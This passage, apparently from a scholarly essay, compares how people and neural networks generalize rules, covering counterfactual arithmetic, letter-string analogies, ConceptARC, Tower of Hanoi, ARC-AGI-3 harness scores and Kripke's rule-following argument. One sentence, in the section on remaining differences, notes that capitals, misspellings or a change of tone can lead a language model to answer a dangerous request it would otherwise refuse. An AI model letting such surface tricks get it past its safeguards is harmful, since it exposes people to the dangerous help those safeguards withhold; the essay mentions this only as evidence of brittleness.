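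A model's accuracy can also change unevenly with depth, as people's does. With its reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94% at depth one, 75% at depth two and 93% at depth four on medium-difficulty questions about plausible sentences. Reasoning also removed much of the decline on other questions. On easy questions about implausible sentences at depth six, such as ones in which doctors deliver mail, it raised Claude's score from 43% to 92%.

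In the other study, by White and Arase, models lost little accuracy overall when choosing the grammatical sentence in pairs with increasingly rare words. White and Arase also gave 720 of the pairs to three native English speakers, who could choose a sentence or say they could not decide. These pairs were of twelve kinds, including eight on which the models' accuracy had declined.

| Words in the eight declining kinds of pair | People, when they decided | People undecided | Models, all pairs | Models, pairs that people could judge |
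|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 97.7% | 15.6% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Rare | 91.5% | 21.4% | 84.5% | 88.3% |
| Very rare | 87.7% | 32.5% | 83.3% | 88.4% |

Human accuracy fell by ten points, excluding the growing number of pairs that people left undecided. If those count as failures, it fell from 82% to 59%. The usual reason was vocabulary. For example, to reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a reader has to know that "flounce" doesn't take an object. On three other kinds of pair, where the models had been stable, human accuracy stayed at about 98%.

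The last column covers only the pairs for which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence. On those pairs the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2, so ambiguous or obscure sentences account for some of it but not all. People also got worse with rare words, on the same kinds of sentence as the models. The results do not show that the models decline more than people, since White and Arase chose the eight kinds of sentence because the models had declined on them, used different sentences at each level of rarity, and let people abstain while the models had to choose. They describe the exercise as a check on sentence quality, not a controlled estimate of how rarity affects people.

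### Symbols in people and in networks

Griffiths and colleagues conclude from the growing similarity between people and networks that the traditional behavioural evidence for symbols in the human mind is no longer enough by itself. That evidence is that people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences that nobody has said before, and learn from a few examples. It was persuasive as long as only symbol systems could do these things, but networks now do them too. For instance, about 67% of the sentences from GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and networks trained by meta-learning can learn an artificial language from a small sample.

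Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They think logic and grammar describe the problems that minds solve (Marr's computational level), while something closer to a neural network may describe how minds solve them. They also stress that networks show these abilities only after training on the products of symbol systems, such as language and computer code.

Training might have built a symbol system out of a network's weights, in which case the behaviour would still be a good sign of symbols, in networks as well as in people. Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility and want researchers to look inside networks to find out. Until researchers know whether these networks contain symbols, they cannot tell which conclusion the shared behaviour supports, so the old evidence remains inconclusive. Griffiths and colleagues also suggest that networks are becoming a good account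 of how human minds work, but supporting that claim takes much more than similar scores.

### Differences that remain

The case for a real difference between people and networks now rests mainly on how much data networks need, how easily small changes disrupt them, and what kinds of mistakes they make. It no longer depends on human accuracy staying constant as cases become less familiar.

Language models train on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times the estimated 10 million to 100 million that a human learner receives. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on human amounts of text are much less capable. This is strong evidence that people and networks start with different assumptions about what to learn. It is weaker evidence about what they eventually learn, because two learners can need different amounts of data to learn the same method.

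Griffiths and colleagues also concede that small changes can affect networks in unexpected ways. Capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. People are sensitive to irrelevant details too, as the card task shows, but the details that affect them seem to be different, since few people would be misled by capital letters.

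Mistakes are more informative, because different methods tend to produce different errors. On the card task, the models were generally more accurate than people but also more likely to choose a card the rule did not apply to. People more often chose the two cards mentioned in the rule. Lampinen and colleagues say this may reflect different processes, but they add that the models' errors sometimes looked more human when their answers were scored another way.

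Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, found a sharper contrast when they repeated a 1988 experiment with language models. In the original, people read 24 sentences of an invented language and then judged 96 others. Each sentence had two phrases, each a marker followed by a content word, and each marker went with its own group of content words. People hardly ever accepted words in the wrong order but often accepted a marker with a word from the wrong group. Their judgments also improved during the test, especially when the markers were frequent. GPT-4o never accepted an ungrammatical sentence but rejected about 40% of the grammatical ones. The reasoning model o3-mini rejected nearly everything, and in many runs its output described comparing each sentence with the ones it had been given.

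Such explanations are unreliable evidence of what a model did, and Ma and Xu ran each version only five times, with o3-mini set to low reasoning effort. In another of their experiments, on plural endings, o3-mini behaved like human adults but GPT-4o did not. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also reports a similarity between people and a network trained by meta-learning: both learn a rule better when examples of one type are grouped together than when the types alternate. The pattern of errors therefore varies by model and task, and no single human pattern distinguishes people from networks in general.

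### What is left of premise 4

Premise 4 is false as a general claim. People do worse on card problems when the rules are arbitrary, even when the logic is the same, and they do worse on longer answers in a language they have just learned. They also did worse on some grammatical contrasts when the words were rare.

The weaker claim that people's accuracy declines less than networks' may be true. It fits the results on the simple letter puzzles, and on SCAN-like tasks if the network has had only ordinary training. It does not fit the card task, where people scored close to chance and most of the models did better. The comparison therefore has to be made separately for each task and model. Even a smaller decline shows only that people are more reliable, because the steepness of a decline doesn't identify the mechanism.

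If falling accuracy proves that networks are matching patterns, it also proves that people are when they choose the wrong cards. Most researchers would rather say that people have the relevant ability and that something else interfered, such as limited memory for nested clauses or an unknown word. Griffiths and colleagues note that similar explanations may apply to some failures of networks. Experiments are needed to test whether they do. The native speakers in White and Arase's study had an advantage over the models here because they could say when they didn't know a word.

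## Failing to find a rule and failing to apply it

A solver can get a problem wrong because it never found the rule, or because it found the rule but misread a digit, lost its place or ran out of room to write. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures, so the low scores behind premise 3 are weak evidence about abstraction until someone works out which kind produced them.

### Competence, performance and auxiliary demands

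In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. Linguists use this distinction to explain why a native speaker who knows the grammar can still lose track of a sentence with three nested clauses. A student can also perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and perform badly because they panic in the exam. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms in a way that also applies to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

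The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes two opposite mistakes that the distinction helps to avoid. One is to credit a model with a human ability too readily because its output looks human. The other is to deny it an ability because it works in an unfamiliar way or makes mistakes that people also make. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers guard mainly against the first mistake, since they often question whether a model's success shows real ability but rarely question whether a failure shows a lack of it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which a model needs near-perfect scores to get credit for knowing grammar, while people's errors don't count against them.

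An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf take an example from a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. To test whether a model tracks subject-verb agreement, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, as White and Arase did with rare words. The second method often gives higher scores. Answering the question requires explicit judgements about sentences, and a model could be bad at those even if it tracks agreement well.

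A comparison between people and models is unfair if only one of them is prepared for the task. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at grammatical agreement in nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts in 2023, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

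Limits on computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights, it favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds.

This distinction can be used to excuse any failure, because a defender can always imagine "ideal conditions" under which the system would have succeeded. The excuse needs independent support. The system should do badly on a separate test of the demand blamed for the failure, and it should recover when the researcher removes that demand. Removing the demand also mustn't do the task for the system, in the way that giving a pupil a calculator in an addition test prevents careless slips but also does the addition.

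### Addition in base 9

A "counterfactual task" is a familiar task with one convention changed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues built eleven of them for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), including Python with list items numbered from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. Like Lewis and Mitchell after them, they expected a model with a general procedure to do about equally well on the familiar and changed versions.

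Wu and colleagues tested addition with two-digit numbers in five bases. To check that the models understood each base, they also asked for the number that comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, the number after 18 is 20, because there is no digit 9. The table gives GPT-4's results when it worked through the sums step by step.

| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
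| Naming the next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Adding, no examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Adding, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 usually gave the correct next number in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong, so misunderstanding the convention explains little of the drop. Wu and colleagues admit that they could not match the difficulty exactly, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, but that can hardly account for a drop of 60 points. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. That looks like an effect of how often each base appears in the training data.

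The last row changes how to read the row above it. Worked examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so GPT-4 could already add in base 9 fairly reliably once it was shown how. Most of its failures without examples came from not finding the right procedure when given only the words "base 9". Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that more examples seemed unlikely to close it. They conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in these models.

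They did not test people. They suggested that people might also do worse in an unfamiliar base if rushed, but would have the competence to succeed with enough time. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their set-up may not have given the models enough room to work.

### The letter-string dispute

The same question arose over analogies. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of its analogy problems, including letter strings such as a b c d → a b c e. Lewis and Mitchell then tested people and GPT models on simple letter-string puzzles that used shuffled alphabets or symbols. These changes lowered the models' accuracy but hardly affected people's. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the puzzles, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

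In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that shuffled alphabets test something besides analogy. Their own shuffled alphabet began with x y l k w b f z t and later contained the sequence q a h v g m. One puzzle was to work out what k w b f should become if q a h v becomes q a h m. The letter m comes two places after v, and t comes two places after f, so the answer is k w b t. They argued that solving this requires converting letters into positions by counting along the list, and that language models are known to count badly.

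To test this explanation, the researchers gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. It did significantly worse than people without code, but with code its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The reported error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles when the letters moved one place and 30 of 60 when they moved two. The researchers did not tell GPT-4 to use code to find positions. It did about as well with a second alphabet made up for the study, so it had not simply memorised published answers.

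This is a good result, but it doesn't establish that counting was the problem. Lewis and Mitchell had separately measured something close to that demand. GPT-4 always gave the right next letter in a shuffled alphabet, and it gave the right previous letter 97% of the time, even where the shuffle had moved the letters. They object that a solver needs only the idea of "next" and "previous", not the knowledge that b is the sixth letter. Millière and Rathkopf answer that a solver still has to keep track of how many steps to take, which people can do easily by looking back at the alphabet. That is a reasonable defence for puzzles with two-place moves, but it is weaker for one-place moves, where there is only one step to track.

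Lewis and Mitchell's check also has a gap. They named the relation and asked the model to apply it, but in a puzzle the solver sees two strings and has to notice that one letter follows the other in an unfamiliar alphabet. A model could pass the check and still fail to find the rule in a puzzle. Neither side scored finding the rule and applying it separately. Barman and colleagues have since done so for functions.

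The experiment with code changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. It also let the model write out its reasoning at length instead of having to give only the answer, and Webb and colleagues ran it again whenever it declined to answer. Written reasoning might have raised the score by itself, as it did on ciphers, but they did not test it without code.

The code may also have done part of the solving. It turned q a h v → q a h m into 12 13 14 15 → 12 13 14 17. This removes the unfamiliar alphabet as well as the counting, and leaves a pattern in ordinary numbers that a solver relying on familiar patterns could handle. Lewis and Mitchell point out that code helped most on puzzles where such number patterns are useful. GPT-4 with code solved 64 of the 80 puzzles of these kinds, but only 6 of the 40 that required sorting a string or repairing a letter out of place. But GPT-4 came up with the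 translation itself, and turning a strange problem into a familiar one is a sensible way to solve it.

Many of the wrong answers on sorting and repair followed a rule other than the intended one. For example, if x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet. But the second and fourth letters have also changed places, so a solver who swaps those letters in the next string has followed a rule that fits the example. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 (46%) followed an alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

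Counting does not explain Lewis and Mitchell's other result, on grids of digits with one blank. GPT-4 solved 81% when the blank was in the bottom right corner and 48% when it could be anywhere, while people solved 72% and 77%, respectively. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine trials. Some other auxiliary demand may be responsible, since a model trained to continue text might fill a gap more easily at the end. But nobody has shown this, so for now the grids are better evidence of brittleness than the alphabets are.

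Lewis and Mitchell showed that these GPT models were less robust than people when the models had to answer briefly, but not that the models lacked a general ability to form analogies. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find many of the rules once it had code and room to reason, though it remains unclear from their work which of the two made the difference.

### Right answers and intended rules

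Asking for the rule as well as the answer can separate failures to find a rule from failures to apply it. Beger and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles. The puzzles are similar to, but simpler than, those in ARC-AGI-1, the test François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure humanlike abstract reasoning. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 88% at high effort, while the best program in the 2024 competition scored 54%. Beger and colleagues wanted to know whether scores like these reflected the intended abstractions.

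ConceptARC has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. People saw the puzzle grids as images. The models got them as images or as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. In some runs, the models could use Python.

| Solver | Right grid, text | Right grid, images | Right grid, images and Python | Intended rule, images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
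| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested | not tested |

Judged by accuracy, o3 is slightly better than people with text and almost helpless with images. The rules give a different impression of both.

Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and incorrect. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size and then by colour code and remove the first two. It fits all the examples, so it counts as unintended, although it gave the wrong grid on the test. The rule from o3 was to remove the smallest objects. It doesn't fit the examples, so it counts as incorrect.

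When the puzzles were given as text, accuracy overstated the models' ability because the digits gave them patterns that the pictures don't contain. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, but unlike colours they have an order. In a puzzle that required picking the middle colour of a row, Claude's rule was to take the rarest digits, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right grid, but renumbering the colours could change the rule's answer without changing the picture. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method just because people don't use it. They propose judging methods by their generality instead, but a rule that depends on arbitrary colour codes fails that standard too.

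With images, the models often found the rule but couldn't produce the grid, so accuracy understated their ability. Judging from the table, this happened on at least 10.8% of the puzzles for o3 and at least 17.7% for Gemini. The models had trouble even recognising the size of a grid, and Python helped o3 by letting it run image-processing software. Poor vision also made the rules harder to find. With text and Python, o3 gave both the right grid and the intended rule on roughly 55% of the puzzles. With images, it gave the intended rule on only 40%, even counting puzzles where its grid was wrong.

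The comparison with people is less certain because the team could not classify 19% of the human rules. The earlier figures for correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule were 27% for o3 and 7% for people. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human figure would rise to 26%. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values. This may be partly because the models saw the grids as tables of digits, which a person would also naturally describe in terms of cells. Nobody has yet tested this by giving people the text version.

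A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could produce the grid by some other process and then describe it with a rule that fits. A match is more convincing when the rule is odd and the grid contains exactly the errors that following it would produce, because a coincidence is then less likely.

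A model's rule for a puzzle can also vary between runs. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, only 54% to 56% of the rules received the same classification every time, though the overall proportions were stable. The rules are therefore good evidence of how often a model relies on unintended patterns, but a single rule does not show that the model has a fixed method for that puzzle.

### Puzzles with a known rule

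In ConceptARC the solver has to find the rule. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models the rules and tested them on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move.

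All the reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell to zero or near-zero accuracy beyond some problem size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning as the problems grew. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

They also report that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. A model that is given the algorithm does not have to find it, so its remaining failures are failures to apply it. The collapse is therefore good evidence that the models could not reliably carry out a long procedure, but poor evidence about whether they can discover an abstract rule.

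*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared soon afterwards, argues that the study confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Its acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The second objection concerns a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs. With that boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, so a score of zero at those sizes doesn't show a failure of reasoning. This objection doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

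The objection about output length is only partly right. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, the full list of moves takes 40,950 tokens for twelve disks and 81,910 for thirteen, so every model must fail at thirteen. But Shojaee and colleagues say that the models cut back their reasoning well before they reached the limit. The reply suggests that models have some awareness of their limits, so they may stop early because they predict that the full list won't fit. A model that stops for this reason gets the same score as one that has lost track of the solution.

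The reply also recommends accepting solutions in other forms. A short program can print the moves for any number of disks, so asking for the program would remove the demand for a long output. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model could reproduce the program from its training data. As with the letter strings, removing the auxiliary demand makes the problem more familiar.

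The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, but ten disks require 1,023 moves, so a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish only 36% of the time. The study's sliding-checkers puzzle needs just 15 moves for six checkers, and the same solver would finish it 99% of the time if it knew which moves to make. Finding those moves is the hard part because the checkers can get stuck.

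### One model with two scores

Later models can plan through long games whose rules they have to discover. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's first test, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, preferably in few moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

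The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
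|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar effect. It scored 7.8% in the official harness, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes its improvement over that score to retained reasoning and condensed conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if both models had taken the same test.

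This case meets the requirements for an auxiliary demand better than the earlier cases. Astra recovered almost completely once the demand was gone, and the Provider Adapter doesn't obviously solve any part of the game. It restores the model's own earlier thinking, which people playing the games never lose. The second score therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people.

But whether the demand is auxiliary depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. If note-taking is part of the ability being measured, 62.7% is the relevant score. The standard harness is also the same for every company's model. ARC Prize now reports both scores, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims, based on the higher one, that the model "saturates" the test.

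Neither figure identifies the mechanism, but two other observations help. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels, which counts against blind trial and error. Astra's notes also recorded objects, positions and the effects of actions in a compact notation, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". These notes are better evidence than the rules in ConceptARC, because the standard harness discards the rest of the model's reasoning, so its earlier reasoning can affect a later move only through the notes. The notes look like operations on variables, at least in games that ARC Prize describes as having fixed mechanics and definite goals.

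## Why no finite set of results fixes the rule

However many games GPT-6 Astra wins, its record will fit several incompatible hypotheses about what it would do in the next one. This problem, called underdetermination, applies to every solver, because a test has finitely many items and a rule such as addition covers infinitely many cases. It casts doubt on the step from the premises to the conclusion in the four-premise argument.

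### Plus, quus and grue

The best-known version of the problem comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In outline, following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*:

1. A woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125.
2. A sceptic says that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.
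3. Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, since the two functions agree on every pair of numbers she has met.
4. To refute the sceptic, she must point to some fact about herself that made plus the function she meant.
5. The sceptic rejects every fact she offers. If she says that she learned to add by counting marbles, he asks how "count" came to mean counting and not "quounting", which gives the same results for all the heaps she has counted so far.

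She might reply that she would have given the ordinary sum for any other pair of numbers. But some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and a function that agrees with addition on all the shorter ones and gives 5 for the rest fits every answer she would ever give. If she regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7, she may mean plus and be getting it wrong, or be following some other rule correctly. Distinguishing competence from performance raises the same difficulty.

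Kripke's sceptic claims that there is no fact about what she meant. The dispute about networks depends only on the weaker claim that a finite list of answers doesn't show which function produced them, and Step 3 is enough to support that. Kripke did not endorse the sceptic's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out.

Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about colours in 1955. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined in 2101 would be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue. Goodman argued that the date in the definition is no reason to reject "grue", because whether a colour word needs a date depends on the vocabulary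 one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its reverse, "bleen", in which blue and green are exchanged, would need the date to define "green". Goodman preferred "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions. Nobody has a comparable record for the categories that a network uses internally.

### Different mechanisms with the same answers

Plus and quus are different functions, so a tester can tell them apart by asking about large enough numbers. Two other arguments concern different mechanisms that give the same answers to every question a tester could ask.

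In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson considered whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. A theory about how a mind stores information predicts nothing until it also describes a process that uses the information, and a suitable change in the process can cancel any change in the storage. Suppose one machine stores 47 and 85 and adds them. Another stores each number doubled, as 94 and 170, and halves both before adding. Both print 132, and they will agree on every other sum. The same method works for any code that a process can reverse.

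The second machine does the first machine's work with extra steps, so it should be slower unless each of its steps is faster. Most people would also prefer the simpler hypothesis. Speed and simplicity are reasonable grounds for choosing between the two, but neither comes from the machines' answers. Anderson thought that only decisive physiological evidence could settle the question about images.

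The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass a conversational test without any intelligence. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time the tester types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It would pass any test of that length.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because a single message of 100 characters, drawn from a set of 30, can take about 10¹⁴⁸ forms, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed only a machine that was possible in principle, but size limits what a real network can store. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and a network with a trillion weights could not store their sums one by one. If it does well on a random sample of them, it isn't using a lookup table. It could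 still be using a patchwork of heuristics, which takes far less storage. A similarity-based system can also have almost the same accuracy curve as a noisy rule, as the earlier calculation with a 3% error rate showed.

### A hundred copies of one network

Quus and Block's machine are contrived, but ordinary training produces similar cases by accident. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began with the same pre-trained weights and saw the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

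The copies scored almost the same on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences where a particular shortcut fails, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the last three rows below, the first sentence does not imply the second, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
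|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the copies as two groups, one that used syntactic features and one that treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The last row shows that even the best copy accepted at least 96% of the false passives, so no copy in either group had learned a general rule about who did what to whom. The better copies seem to have had more partial rules.

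D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data. Those networks may behave very differently on other data. The team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 50,000 test photographs, chance would explain a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points on the pixelated versions. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

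D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two copies of the system had nearly the same calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) for the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration for a fifth type.

Underspecification is different from a conflict between the training data and the intended task. If the data reward a shortcut that the intended rule doesn't allow, every trained copy of a model should acquire the same fault. By that standard, BERT's failure on passives looks like a fault of the data or the design, since all the copies share it, while its failure on swapped subjects and objects depends heavily on chance. A researcher with one copy could not tell these failures apart. Studies of commercial models usually have only one trained copy to test, so they are weaker evidence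 for premise 3 when it is about networks in general.

### Addition beyond the trained length

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to the testing of language models. The training data correspond to the woman's past sums. A new test adds only finitely many more cases, so a good score on it does not establish that the model has the rule.

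Examples alone never determine a rule, but a learner also has tendencies of its own that favour some ways of continuing over others. So a model may have learned a rule even though it has seen only finitely many examples. A child who has only added small numbers goes on to add large ones correctly. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network does the same.

Barman and colleagues trained language models to add numbers up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. Some models received only text, while others also received information about each number's value or labels showing which column each digit belongs to.

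| Model and longest number in training | Input | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Text only | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Number values | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text only | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Number values | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
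| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Text only | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Number values | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The text-only Llama model behaves much like someone who means quus. It adds well up to 15 digits and gets almost everything wrong after that. Three of the six text-only models provide weaker evidence because they scored between 30% and 76% even on familiar lengths, so they had not mastered addition there.

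The column labels contain no information about carrying, yet they raised Qwen's accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34%. Part of the collapse therefore probably came from losing track of which digits to add together. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both representing the number and applying the procedure, and that their measurements do not fully separate the two abilities.

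### Sudden failure with the right rule

Barman and colleagues also assume that a system following a rule would either extend it to longer cases or get worse gradually as memory or precision runs short. They therefore interpret a sudden collapse as a sign that the system had no rule.

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, describe a system that contradicts this premise. It learns to reverse a string of symbols, and its memory labels positions with a clock that returns to its starting point after L steps. On strings of up to L symbols, it makes no mistakes. On longer ones it confuses positions that are L steps apart and sometimes retrieves the wrong symbol. For random strings made of two symbols, He and Wu calculate that the share of correct symbols at length n is

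(L + ½(n − L)) / n

The first L answers are right, and each later one is right half the time, so the chance that the whole string is right is ½ to the power n − L. When L is 40, the two scores are very different.

| Length of string | Symbols right | Whole strings right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 45 | 94% | 3% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.1% |

As in the cipher tests, strict scoring makes a gradual decline look abrupt. This may have affected Barman and colleagues' results too, since they counted a sum as correct only if every digit was right. They had a good reason to score this way, because scores for individual digits can hide related errors.

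He and Wu trained their system on strings of at most five symbols. When they enlarged its clock without further training, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. Enlarging the memory in this way showed that the rule had been intact throughout, which the shape of the decline did not show.

### Forming, applying and repeating a function

Barman and colleagues also tested separately whether models could form a function, apply it and repeat it. For these tests they used ten openly available models with between 135 million and 70 billion weights, and switched off the reasoning mode in those that had one. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that reason at length.

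The tests of the first two abilities used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write her income as (a − b − c)d. It then received its own formula and the numbers from a second problem with the same structure, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 for other purposes, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

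Two of the models scored almost the same when they solved the second problems directly, with 91.6% for Qwen3-32B and 90.2% for Qwen3-8B. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a real difference that the direct scores did not show. With numbers of up to 13 digits, their scores with formulas fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, and OLMo-2-32B got nothing right.

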